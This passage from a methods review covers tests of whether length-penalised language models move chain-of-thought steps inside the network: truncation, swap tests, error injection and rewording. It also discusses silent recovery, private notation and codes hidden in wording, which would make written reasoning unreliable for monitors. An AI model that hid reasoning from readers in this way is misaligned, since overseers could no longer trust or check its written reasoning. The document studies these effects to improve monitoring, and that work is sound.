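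A match is also all or nothing. If a step raises the model's probability for the right answer from 0.05 to 0.40, but a wrong answer is still ahead at 0.45, neither curve moves. Recording the probability of the right answer after each step avoids this. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate

ℓ_k = (1/|a|) · ln p(a | question, first k steps)

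where a is the right answer and |a| is its length in tokens. A step's gain is the amount by which ℓ_k exceeds the highest value at any earlier point, or zero if it doesn't. A step that only restores confidence the model had lost therefore gets no credit.

For the wordy theatre solution, the probability of 1,674 might go like this:

| Text the model has seen | Probability of 1,674 |
|---|---|
| The question only | 0.05 |
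| 17 × 24 = 408 | 0.30 |
| The double-check | 0.30 |
| 408 − 129 = 279 | 0.90 |
| "So we have 279 usable seats" | 0.90 |

The two calculations are enough to reach the answer, and the check and the repetition add nothing. If a penalised checkpoint already assigns 1,674 a probability of 0.90 before writing the result of either calculation, while the control still assigns it 0.05, the penalised checkpoint can now do the missing calculations internally.

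Li and colleagues found that most steps barely raise the probability and that only 4 per cent raise it by more than 0.5. Steps with such large effects make up a smaller share of longer solutions. This fits the evidence that models keep writing well after settling on an answer, although some steps may help only in combination with later ones.

Plotting the plain probability next to its logarithm is useful because an early step that only narrows down the size of the answer can look decisive on the logarithmic scale, where going from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as going from 0.1 to 1. Li and colleagues also built their measure into a training reward, with a length penalty that falls hardest on low-gain steps. For a model trained that way, the measure is no longer independent evidence, because the reward depends on it.

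If a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, the investigator can sample, say, 20 forced answers at each cut and count the correct ones. With 20 cuts in each of 500 CoTs, this requires 200,000 short answers per checkpoint. The error bars should come from the variation between questions, as with any repeated samples.

### What a forced answer measures

Forcing an early answer can make the model do steps internally that it would otherwise have written out. If the investigator stops the theatre solution after 408, the model may subtract 129 and multiply by 6 while it produces the answer, even though it hadn't settled on 1,674 when it was stopped. An early right answer therefore shows that the model could do without the remaining text on that question, but not that it had already done the work.

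Early answers can also overstate what the model can do internally if it keeps reasoning after the cut. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that after very early cuts, several models compensated by reasoning in the answer section, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only a final answer, as instructed. Writing the beginning of the answer for the model and capping the answer's length prevents most of this, as in the test with no reasoning.

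Interrupting a model can also lower its score. Wang and colleagues stopped their seven reasoning models after 1,500 tokens, made each one answer, and compared these forced answers with Jev's. When both read the same last 1,000 tokens or so, Jev was right 65 per cent of the time and the reasoning models 57 per cent, so the text apparently supported more right answers than the models gave. But Jev also did much better with no reasoning to read, at 68 per cent against 53 on the full set of questions, so its own knowledge could explain a large part of its lead. GPT-6 Luna is a fairer comparison because it scored 54 per cent from the questions alone, close to the reasoning models' 53. On questions where the cut removed some reasoning, it beat the forced answers by only about 2.4 points. Forced answers probably do understate what the text supports, but by less than 8 points.

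How the answer is forced also seems to matter. Jev's lead was 6.9 points for the five models that Wang and colleagues interrupted with a strict protocol, and 12.8 points for two models where they closed the thinking block. They used the two methods on different models, so either the method or the models could explain the difference.

As in the test with no reasoning, the penalised model is probably more used to the format than the control, so it may seem to settle on an answer earlier even if no reasoning has moved inside the model. The few-shot examples for this test should be interrupted solutions, each followed by a bare answer.

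Probing offers a rough cross-check. A probe is a small classifier, trained here to predict the final answer from a model's activations without interrupting the model. Boppana and colleagues found that probes and forced answers broadly agreed for the large models. In smaller versions of R1, forced answers lagged behind the probes, perhaps because the interrupting prompt was unlike anything the model would write. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models on tasks that need many steps, such as deciding whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times. The probe did no better than guessing until the model had counted the last digit, and then it was over 90 per cent accurate. On easier tasks it found rough early signs of the answer.

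If forced answers come earlier in a penalised checkpoint but a probe trained on that checkpoint shows no change, the format is the likelier explanation. Probe results alone aren't conclusive, because the model may not use the information that a probe can detect. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read the carries in addition problems from a model's activations, but altering those activations didn't reliably change the answer in the way a different carry should.

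### Swapping text between checkpoints

A truncation curve can change because the model writes different text or because it has become better at answering from the same text. The swap test separates these two causes by having one checkpoint answer from another's partial reasoning. A control model and a penalised model each answer from their own text and from the other's, which gives four combinations. The investigator cuts each text just before the answer first appears, forces the model to answer, and scores the answer for correctness.

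These invented figures are percentages of right answers.

| What training did | Control reads control's text | Penalised model reads control's text | Control reads penalised model's text | Penalised model reads its own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped padding | 80 | 82 | 79 | 81 |
| Taught the model to do a step internally | 80 | 82 | 55 | 79 |
| Lost a step | 80 | 82 | 55 | 57 |

If the penalised model only dropped padding, its shorter text is nearly as useful to the control as the control's own. If a step has moved inside or been lost, the text lacks something the control needs, and the penalised model can supply it only if the step has moved inside. The number to report is the penalised model's lead over the control on the short text minus its lead on the long text. This is (79 − 55) − (82 − 80) = 22 points when the step has moved inside, and zero when the step is lost or only padding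 was dropped. With 500 questions, its standard error is about 4 points if the four scores vary independently, and usually less when all four use the same questions.

Cutting both texts at earlier points as well shows where the two models' accuracy diverges. In the theatre problem, the investigator could stop the control's text before 408. If the penalised model answers correctly from there much more often than the control does, the difference must come from the models, because both were given the same text.

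The test can miss migration when the control could already do the step silently, as a strong model probably could with 17 × 24. The control then does the missing step silently, and the result looks as if the shorter text had dropped only padding. The investigator still has to check which intermediate results are missing from the text.

Private notation can produce the opposite error. If a penalised model wrote every step in abbreviations that only it understood, the control would do badly even though no reasoning had moved inside the model. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give some reason to think this might happen. They trained small models on GSM8K, some by reinforcement learning on right answers and some by imitating worked solutions, then asked outside models to guess each final answer from part of the text. For Llama and Gemma models, the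 text was harder to follow after reinforcement learning. Even models whose reinforcement learning runs differed only in random seed had more trouble reading one another's text than the imitation-trained models did. For Qwen models, which could already solve many of the problems, the text did not become harder for outside models to follow.

One way to check is to have another model rewrite the penalised text in plain words, and to reject any rewrite that adds a number or conclusion. If the control's accuracy recovers, the notation was the problem. Sullivan and Koller also withheld the question so that a reader couldn't solve the problem independently. That suits their purpose but is risky with very short CoTs, which may rely on details in the question. For example, "279 usable, so 1,674" depends on the ticket price, and without it the text would seem to contain less than it does.

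When the readers do see the question, their own knowledge can affect the comparison. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the weaker models scored almost identically on AIME when they had to answer from the same partial text. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, their scores differed before they saw any of the text, and their ranking stayed roughly the same through much of the reasoning. The swap test should therefore include each reader's score on the question alone, and it will be clearest on problems that readers can't answer from memory.

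Dalton ran the closest published experiment, on three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first was trained on worked examples, the second also on preferred answers, and the third also with reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint answered addition problems using CoTs written by the others. Given the same CoTs, all three were about equally accurate, and all did best with those from the final checkpoint. Training seems to have improved the CoTs more than the model's ability to use them.

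However, the readers saw complete CoTs, so they could often have copied the answer, which would hide differences between readers. The three stages also used different data, and the experiment didn't vary length pressure. Running it with partial CoTs on checkpoints trained with a length penalty would be a fairly small change. Dalton suggests also testing shortened CoTs with an intermediate result missing or wrong. The text that a length penalty removes may have helped the model check its work or recover from a mistake, so accuracy could hold up on clean text but collapse in this test.

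## Inserting errors into the reasoning

Error injection makes one step of the written reasoning wrong, rather than removing text as a truncation test does, and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose the investigator changes 17 × 24 = 408 to 17 × 24 = 418 in the theatre solution. An answer of 1,734 dollars would show that the answer depended on the written number. If the model still answers 1,674, the investigator needs to know whether it wrote the correction down.

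Lanham and colleagues ran this experiment with the same model and eight multiple-choice tests they used for truncation. A second language model rewrote one sentence of the CoT to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there and answered. In one AQuA question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of the population that owns at least four. The right answer is 7.2 per cent. After the second model changed the 24 to 20 in the CoT, the original model calculated 20 per cent of 30 per cent as 6 per cent. That wasn't one of the five options, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

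The model clearly followed the error, but the scoring could easily have missed it. Of the options, 7.2 is slightly closer to 6 than 4.67 is. If the model had picked the option nearest to 6, it would have given its original answer again, and the test would have recorded no change. Questions with open numerical answers avoid this problem and let the investigator calculate beforehand which wrong answer the error should lead to.

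Lanham and colleagues summarised the results as an AOC, calculated as for truncation but using the position of the error instead of the cut. The AOC was 0.52 on AQuA and 0.07 on ARC Easy, the easy science questions. It was higher than the truncation AOC on all eight tests. Some of the difference may be noise, because the model writes a new continuation after the error, which sometimes leads to a different answer even when no error has been inserted.

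### Choosing the step and the error

The inserted error has to be one that would change the answer if the model carried it through. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, checked this by hand for each of their errors. They compared three kinds of error. A copying error misstates a number from earlier in the text, such as a ticket price of $7 when the question gives $6. A calculation error changes a new result, such as 408. A propagated error changes that result everywhere it has appeared so far. GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors and least often from propagated ones.

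Calculation errors are the most useful for studying migration. The model can recover from a wrong ticket price by copying the right one from the question, but to recover from 418 it has to multiply 17 by 24 again. In the wordy theatre solution, 408 also appears in the double-check. An investigator who corrupts the solution after the double-check has been written should change both copies, or the model can take the right number from the unchanged one.

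Inserting an error also requires deleting the text after it. If the original "408 − 129 = 279" stayed in place, the model could copy 279 from it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore deletes every step after the corrupted one. It also uses only questions the model originally got right.

Errors usually do more damage when they come early in the reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted reasoning by Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. The model gave a wrong answer 33.5 per cent of the time when the error came a quarter of the way through, 27.4 per cent at the halfway point and 22.5 per cent at three quarters.

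The error also has to be believable, since a model may ignore an absurd one. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) imitates the mistakes its test model makes on its own, by changing a number slightly or swapping an operator for its inverse. Errors written by a language model need checking. Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80 per cent of theirs plausible. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had one model write flawed reasoning for 8,499 problems, then rejected 1,313 after screening by another model and human review.

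It is less clear whether the size of the error matters. Yee and colleagues added either 1 or 101 to a number, and all three of their models recovered more often from the larger error. GPT-4's extra recoveries came with an explicit correction, while most of those from Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 came without one. Jia and Mu compared adding 1 with roughly doubling the number, and the share of wrong answers differed by at most 4 percentage points. Perhaps a doubled number isn't implausible enough to reveal the error. In any case, every checkpoint should get errors of the same size.

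### Continuing or answering at once

After inserting an error, the investigator can let the model keep writing or make it answer immediately. Letting it continue is closer to normal use and gives it a chance to correct the error in writing. If it has to answer immediately, a correct answer must come from the forward pass or from memory.

Reasoning models complicate this test because they often keep reasoning in the visible answer, as they do in the test without a CoT. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, changed the conclusion of the thinking text, then compared the answers a model gave immediately with those it gave when it could explain first. On GPQA-Diamond, the two answers differed about 30 per cent of the time for four of the six models, and 16 and 51 per cent of the time for the other two. The investigator therefore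 has to read the visible answer as well as the thinking.

Running both versions on each trial is worth the small amount of extra compute. The immediate version needs the same answer prefix and length cap as the test without a CoT. Error injection is mainly practical with open models. Han and colleagues report that commercial services often block edits to a model's reasoning, and that when they put the flawed reasoning in an ordinary message instead, models often treated it as something the user had written.

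### Followed, corrected or silently recovered

The investigator should sort the results by whether the answer changed and how the model reached it. After reading "17 × 24 = 418", a model might continue in any of these ways.

| Outcome | What the model writes next |
|---|---|
| Follows the error | 418 − 129 = 289 usable seats. 289 × 6 = 1,734 dollars. |
| Corrects it in writing | Wait, 17 × 24 is 408. 408 − 129 = 279, and 279 × 6 = 1,674 dollars. |
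| Recovers silently | There are 279 usable seats, so the theatre takes 1,674 dollars. |

Here are invented counts from 200 trials with one model, before and after training that compressed its CoTs.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the error | 140 | 120 |
| Corrects it in writing | 50 | 20 |
| Recovers silently | 10 | 60 |

If we count only right answers, resistance to error rises from 30 to 40 per cent. With separate sets of 200 trials, the standard error of that difference is 4.7 points, so the rise is barely significant. Silent recovery rose from 5 to 30 per cent, about seven times the standard error of that difference. Resistance would also be 40 per cent if 70 of the 80 recoveries after training had been in writing and 10 silent, but the model would then be correcting more of its mistakes where a reader can see them.

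A model that answers 1,500 has neither followed the error nor recovered from it, so such answers need their own category. A model may also write "17 × 24 = 408" again without mentioning that the text gave 418. For measuring migration, this belongs with the written corrections, because the model did the multiplication in its written reasoning. Many studies would call it a silent recovery because the model doesn't mention the error.

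The boundary between written and silent recovery is hard to apply consistently. Jia and Mu had a language model sort over 15,000 recoveries using four differently worded prompts, and the share it labelled silent ranged from 4 to 89 per cent across prompts. Two people who labelled 500 trials agreed on 97 per cent of them, so the distinction is at least usable. But their labels matched those from the study's main prompt only 76 per cent of the time, mostly because that prompt led the model to count silent recoveries as written ones. An investigator should have people label a sample from every checkpoint and choose the prompt whose labels best match theirs. A prompt that works on long CoTs may fail on terse ones, where a correction can be as short as "no, 408".

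### What reasoning models do with an error

In Jia and Mu's main experiment, Gemma 2 recovered silently in 45 per cent of 21,238 trials, corrected the error in writing in 27 per cent and ended with a wrong answer in 28 per cent. Given how much the labels depend on the prompt, only the 28 per cent figure is reliable. The share of wrong answers ranged from 4 per cent on GSM8K to 22 per cent on MMLU and 41 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The 41 per cent figure is probably too high, because people who checked a random sample of the BIG-Bench Hard trials found that the model had followed the error in 24 per cent of them, compared with the study's 44 per cent for the same sample.

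Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answers depend more on the CoT as problems get harder for the model. Their best evidence comes from changing numbers in the reasoning, which led to wrong answers 4 per cent of the time on easy arithmetic (GSM8K) and 64.5 per cent of the time on hard arithmetic. They also say that the kind of error matters very little compared with difficulty. That holds for their data as a whole, but not for the hard arithmetic, where misleading sentences led to wrong answers only 18.6 per cent of the time.

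Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates of silent recovery, in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested Qwen3-4B and three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. For each GSM8K problem, GPT-5 wrote the start of a solution, stopping just after an arithmetic mistake. The model being tested then finished the thinking and gave an answer. The three smaller models corrected the mistake in their thinking less than 6 per cent of the time. But in 55 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the model, they gave the right final answer after their thinking had ended in a wrong result. Qwen3-4B did this in 20 per cent of cases and corrected the mistake in its thinking in another 43 per cent.

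The model probably does most of this correction in its visible answer rather than internally. In one example, a woman collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. The error inserted into the model's thinking is 3 + 4 = 6, and the thinking continues to an answer of 20 dollars. In its visible answer, the model writes 3 + 4 = 7, subtracts 7 from 16 and gets 18 dollars, without mentioning the earlier mistake. Phan and colleagues' other printed examples follow the same pattern. Their result is good evidence that a model can abandon its thinking without saying so, but much weaker evidence that it did the sum internally. Repeating the test with the model required to answer with only a number would settle this.

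They did test two other explanations. To rule out memory, they had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names and numbers, and the R1 models still recovered 69 to 72 per cent of the time. To check whether the models were ignoring the corrupted reasoning and solving the problem afresh, they hid the question. The largest model still recovered in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent when it could see the question. But the corrupted text still contained "3 + 4", so the model could redo the sum from there. A stricter test would hide the question and leave only the statement that she uses 6 eggs a day. The model would then have nothing to recalculate from, so any recovery would have to come from memory or a guess.

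von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, got a rather different picture, partly from the same models. They changed the reasoning of nine open models at five points, using seven kinds of change, from a wrong step to a paragraph of Wikipedia. They kept only problems that every model had solved. Nearly all the models recovered most of the time, often after writing something like "Wait". Expressions of doubt became more common just after the change and returned to normal within about five sentences.

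The difference may come from the text around the error. Von Recum and colleagues mostly changed one step in a model's own long, hesitant reasoning, while Phan and colleagues began with a few tidy sentences from GPT-5. A model that reads tidy text tends to continue in that style and check less. A length-penalised model already writes tidy text, so it may write fewer corrections simply because of its style.

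Reinforcement learning can change the results even without a length penalty. Xiong and colleagues found that a model adopted 41 per cent of altered conclusions on GPQA-Diamond before further reinforcement learning and 30 per cent after it. On a set of factual questions, the share fell from 82 to 50 per cent. Han and colleagues scored a model as faithful on a problem if the flawed reasoning had some effect and the model never changed its position without explaining why, so silent recovery counted as unfaithful. Adding reinforcement learning to a model already trained on worked examples lowered the score from 60 to 46 per cent in one model family and from 61 to 51 per cent in another. Because these changes are large, the no-penalty control is essential here too.

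These studies compare models, tasks and kinds of training, but not levels of length pressure. They also provide little evidence of how often silent recovery happens in unaltered CoTs. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched ordinary CoTs for mistakes that the model had silently corrected, and found none except where the model had probably seen the question in training. Phan and colleagues found correct answers after incorrect reasoning in less than 2 per cent of ordinary solutions. Silent recovery therefore shows that a model can do without a written step, but its normal reasoning may still use that step.

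A model's activations may indicate an error even when the model follows it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect CoT, the probe ranked the correct one higher about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for a classifier that saw only the text. But attempts to use this signal to fix the errors failed. So a probe that detects an inserted error doesn't by itself show that the model has the correct value available.

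### How a shorter CoT changes the result by itself

Dropping idle steps makes an inserted error more likely to change the answer. The model in the truncation example writes eight steps, four of them idle. If it always follows an error in the other four, an error in a randomly chosen step changes the answer half the time. Once the model drops the idle steps, every error changes the answer. That remains true if it then does two of the needed steps internally and writes only the other two. The text therefore seems to matter more after compression, and the test doesn't detect the two steps that moved inside the model, because errors can only be inserted into written steps.

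The investigator can give both models the same corrupted text, so that the position of the error and the surrounding style are the same. To do this, the investigator takes the no-penalty control's solution, changes 408 to 418, and has the control and the penalised model each continue from there. If the penalised model now multiplies internally, it may be more likely than the control to reach the correct answer without mentioning the error.

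Using another model's text seems to distort the results fairly little. Von Recum and colleagues had three models continue one another's altered reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if at least five of eight continuations were right. The strongest model solved 97 to 99 per cent of the problems and the weakest 65 to 68 per cent, whichever model had written the text. These models differ far more in ability than two checkpoints from one experiment would, so the test is also worth running on the penalised model's own text.

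Correcting a mistake takes tokens, and a length penalty discourages the model from using them. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that models wrote more when they had to recover from a wrong first step. In von Recum and colleagues' tests, a wrong step lengthened the reasoning by 9 to 32 per cent for eight of the nine models. A penalised model may therefore stop correcting errors in writing and follow them instead. If the invented counts had gone from 140, 50 and 10 to 180, 10 and 10, the model would have lost most of its checking, with no sign that reasoning had moved inside the model.

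The investigator can add "Wait" after the error to see whether the model can still check its work. When Phan and colleagues did this on GSM8K, the largest model fixed many of the mistakes in its thinking, so the share of cases with wrong thinking but a right answer fell from 74 to 30 per cent. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the cue made almost no difference. If "Wait" brings a penalised model's written corrections back to the control's level, training has probably reduced its tendency to write corrections more than its ability to do so.

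Penalised models may also give less consistent answers, which can look like sensitivity to the inserted errors. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with different kinds of length pressure and asked each question ten times. In the settings where a model's CoT became less useful for predicting its answers to related questions, its consistency also fell by 1 to 9 points.

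Each trial with an inserted error needs a matched trial in which the model continues from the same point with the correct step in place. Suppose the control model gets 5 per cent of the matched trials wrong and the penalised model 15 per cent. With the error inserted, these rates rise to 65 and 70 per cent. The error added 60 percentage points for the control but only 55 for the penalised model, even though the penalised model's higher final rate makes it look more dependent on its text.

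A change in difficulty can have a similar effect. If a length penalty leaves a model barely able to solve a problem, Jia and Mu's results suggest it will follow errors more often there. Restricting the test to questions that both models nearly always get right reduces this effect, but it also excludes the harder questions, where the text matters most.

Even with all these controls, the model can usually recalculate from the question, so the relevant measure is how much more often the penalised model recovers than the control model. If both recover silently in 60 per cent of trials when they have to answer at once, the penalty has probably not changed the model's ability to do that step, even if only one of them still writes it down.

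### Rewording the text instead of corrupting it

A model might also encode information in the wording of its reasoning, for instance by using "so" before one kind of result and "thus" before another. As with private notation, a step could then seem to be missing even though the text still encoded it. Lanham and colleagues suggest that training could produce this if it rewards right answers while implicitly penalising length.

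"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested whether a model relied on the exact wording of its CoT. Another language model reworded the beginning of each CoT, and the original model then continued from there and answered. The rewording model didn't see the question, so it couldn't add a better solution. It didn't reword the end of the CoT, which usually states the answer, because the answer would survive any rewording. Accuracy was nearly the same with and without rewording on almost all the tests, so the exact wording seemed to carry little that the model needed. But that was a 2023 model, and one under strong pressure to shorten its CoT may be more likely to encode information in its wording.

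A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Rewording the CoT lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change Von Recum and colleagues made, including inserting errors. They compared 100 reworded CoTs with the originals by hand to check that the meaning had survived, but the tone had changed. About 15 per cent of sentences in ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, but only 7 per cent did after rewording, and the models continued in the more confident style. Most of the models also wrote much less, so they probably lost accuracy by checking less.

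Suppose rewording the reasoning lowers the control's accuracy from 80 to 77 per cent and the penalised model's from 79 to 62, a loss 14 points larger. To find out why, the investigator can repeat the test with both models answering immediately after the reworded text, so that a change in tone can't cut their checking short. The investigator can also try a second rewording that keeps every expression of doubt and roughly the original length. If the extra loss remains in both tests, the penalised model was probably relying on something in its wording, such as private abbreviations or a hidden code. If it disappears, the model needed only the plain content of the text, and a step missing from that content is more likely to have moved inside the model.

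## Testing the measures on models known to reason internally

A test for whether reasoning has moved inside the model should give a positive result on a model that researchers have trained to reason without writing its reasoning out. Otherwise, a negative result could mean either that no reasoning moved or that the test can't detect the move. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had no separate way to observe a model's real reasoning, so they didn't know how much to trust each of their tests.

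Several kinds of model could now be used to test the measures. But most of their designers wanted faster answers, and few people have tried the measures on them.

### Removing the working a few tokens at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced stepwise internalisation, a method that starts with a model trained to write out its working. Training then continues on the same kind of problem with the first few tokens of the working deleted, then a few more, until the model goes straight from question to answer. In multiplication, for example, the digits are written backwards, so the working for 12 × 34 is "84 + 063" (48 + 360) and the answer is "804" (408). The model first learns to write all of this, then to begin at "4 + 063", and eventually to write only "804".

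After t training steps, the number of tokens removed is

s(t) = ⌊Δ · t / T⌋

where T is the number of steps in one pass through the data and Δ is the number of tokens removed per pass, normally 8. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens of working, so removing it all takes about 31 passes. About 2 per cent of the time, the method removes at least one extra token, which gives the model some practice at the next stage. The training is still fragile. Removing 16 tokens per pass failed on seven-digit multiplication, and of two nine-digit runs that differed only in random seed, one succeeded and the other never recovered.

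After this training, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, got 99 per cent of nine-digit multiplications right without writing out any working. When Deng and colleagues trained it on questions and answers alone, it got none of them right, and only 29 per cent even with four-digit numbers. Both versions had plenty of practice at answering directly, so an unfamiliar format can't explain the difference.

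The results on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, were more mixed. All figures below are percentages. The last column gives the share of the gap between direct answers and written reasoning that internalisation closed.

| Model | With written reasoning | Trained to answer directly | After internalisation | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 13 | 30 | 61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 17 | 35 | 67 |
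| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 28 | 31 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 38 | 51 | 43 |

Phi-3's 3-point gain could be noise. The model mostly failed to do internally the steps it stopped writing, while GPT-2 Small learned to do nearly all of its multiplication internally. An investigator needs to test a measure on both kinds of model, because a good measure has to distinguish between them.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, repeated the four-digit experiment with a two-layer model and looked inside it for the steps it no longer wrote out. The internalised model got every problem right, while a model trained on answers alone got under 1 per cent right. A probe could read the intermediate sums of long multiplication from the internalised model's activations much more accurately than from the other model's. In 12 × 34, for example, the sum for the tens digit is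 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The first layer computed products of pairs of digits and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collected the ones it needed. These results are very direct evidence that the reasoning moved inside the model.

Bai and colleagues also trained a model to multiply without ever showing it written working, by adding a training signal that rewarded it for tracking the running total. High no-CoT accuracy can therefore come from training that never involved written steps. There is less evidence for other tasks. *CausalFlip* (2026) finds that the internal state of a model trained this way on cause-and-effect questions is much closer to that of a model that writes out its reasoning than to that of a model trained to answer directly. But similar training data might also produce similar states, so this is weaker evidence than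 finding the partial products.

### What the three measures should show

No one appears to have run all three measures on a model trained by stepwise internalisation. Deng and colleagues report accuracy and speed. We can still predict roughly what the measures should show, but not all the predictions are encouraging.

On nine-digit multiplication, no-CoT accuracy should rise from near zero to 99 per cent, but possibly not until late in the training schedule. Halfway through, the model can skip the first half of the working but still needs the second, so it will probably fail if it has to answer immediately. GPT-2 Small never managed eleven-digit multiplication without any working, but one checkpoint kept over 70 per cent accuracy while running four times as fast as the original. That checkpoint's no-CoT accuracy was probably close to zero, even though it had stopped writing much of the calculation.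 Asking it for only an early partial product would be a better test.

The truncation curve could also miss the change. Suppose the model needs every written token, so a forced answer is always wrong until the last token is included. With n tokens, the AOC is then 1 − 1/(2n), which is 0.998 for the full 246 tokens and still 0.94 when only eight are left. The area measured in tokens does show the change, falling from about 246 to about 8. The curve can't be drawn when no written working remains.

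Errors in the remaining steps should still change the answer, because the model still needs those steps. A more informative test would give a late checkpoint the starting model's full working, with an error in a step that the checkpoint no longer writes. If the checkpoint has to answer immediately and still gets the right answer, it has probably done that step internally. If it follows the error, the result is hard to interpret, because nothing in the training taught the model to disregard the working it is given.

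The swap test should work best here. When the starting model has to answer from the eleven-digit checkpoint's shortened working, it should usually fail where the checkpoint succeeds. On Phi-3, both should fail.

These experiments would need few resources. Deng and colleagues released their code, data and trained models, and each run took at most 24 hours on one GPU. The failed runs are worth keeping as examples of lost steps. A measure that passes these tests could still fail on a model trained with a length penalty, because that model can choose what to leave out, whereas this schedule always deletes from the beginning. Deleting from the end worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that early steps are easier to internalise because the model can spread the work across the tokens of the question. If so, early steps are also a sensible place to look first in a model trained with a length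 penalty.

### Reasoning behind meaningless text

A model can also produce a lot of text while reasoning internally. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small models on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of short numbers, the model has to decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. Half the training examples included the sums of pairs, and the other half had rows of dots instead.

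With 12 numbers in the list, the model was right every time when dots came before its answer. A model trained to answer immediately was right 66 per cent of the time, which was close to guessing. On a second puzzle, about pairs of numbers, accuracy was 93.6 per cent with dots, 95.1 per cent with written working and 78.7 per cent with immediate answers.

Pfau and colleagues also produced something close to a truncation curve. They retrained only the last attention layer of a trained model to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots, reaching 98 per cent with 60 per cent of the original 184. On an easier version of the task that a model could solve without dots, 2 per cent of the dots were enough, so the retraining alone doesn't explain the curve.

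This model uses its dots only as places to compute, and a reader learns nothing from them. But accuracy drops by about a third without the dots, and cutting them short changes the answers, so an investigator who used only the first two measures would conclude that the model relies heavily on its text. Error injection can't correct that conclusion, because a row of dots contains no step to corrupt. An investigator can't tell from a truncation curve whether the content or the positions are useful without also trying other text of the same length.

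The models were hard to train. When they trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent, no better than answering immediately. Adding written examples helped only when the model could do the steps in parallel, not when each step depended on the last. Newer models benefit from filler without such training, as *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) confirms for two open-weight models.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) came closest to a full trial of the measures in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned copies of Olmo-3-7B to have known faults. One copy wrote reasoning about an unrelated problem before giving the right answer, such as working out dates when asked how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. Another wrote in a private code, and a third had the answer in its prompt and wrote a justification for it.

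For each copy, Liu and colleagues compared the probability of its answer after its own CoT, p, with the probability after some change, q. They scored the difference as

(ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q)

The score is 0.91 if removing the CoT cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and 0 if removing it makes no difference. The researchers predicted that the model with internal reasoning would still appear to need its CoT when it was removed, but that replacing the CoT with unrelated text of the same length would reveal the internal reasoning. During training, the replacement score did move away from the starting model's on all three tasks. Removing the CoT identified the model that already had the answer, and rewording the CoT identified the model that was using a code.

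This supports adding a replacement test to the standard set, with some reservations. The faulty model's own CoT was already unrelated text, so replacing it with more unrelated text would almost certainly make little difference. A length-penalised model would write relevant but incomplete text, which is harder to detect. Liu and colleagues also had trouble keeping accuracy high during this training, and a model that ignores its text and guesses would get the same low score as one that reasons internally. They didn't try truncation curves or error injection.

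### Reasoning in vectors

Latent-reasoning models replace some written steps with vectors that the network feeds back to itself. This lets them take more sequential steps than a single forward pass allows, so they are imperfect substitutes for a model that has only learned to write less. They are still useful for testing the measures because the designer knows exactly which written steps the vectors replaced.

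In Xie and colleagues' system, a small decoder drafts up to five tokens of upcoming reasoning, and a gate determines how much of the draft is reliable. A compressor then turns the reliable part into one vector. On a small Llama model, the system cut the written reasoning from 62 tokens to 26, averaged over four maths tests, and accuracy fell from 56.9 to 54.1 per cent. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell further, from 79.2 to 72.7 per cent.

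The gate tends to hide predictable wording and leave numbers in the text, so much of what it hides may be padding. But the drafts are a readable record of each hidden stretch. An investigator could use them to separate the stretches that contain a calculated result from those that don't, and check whether a measure responds differently to the two. Xie and colleagues didn't run truncation or error tests, and anyone who does will have to decide whether to keep the vectors when cutting the text.

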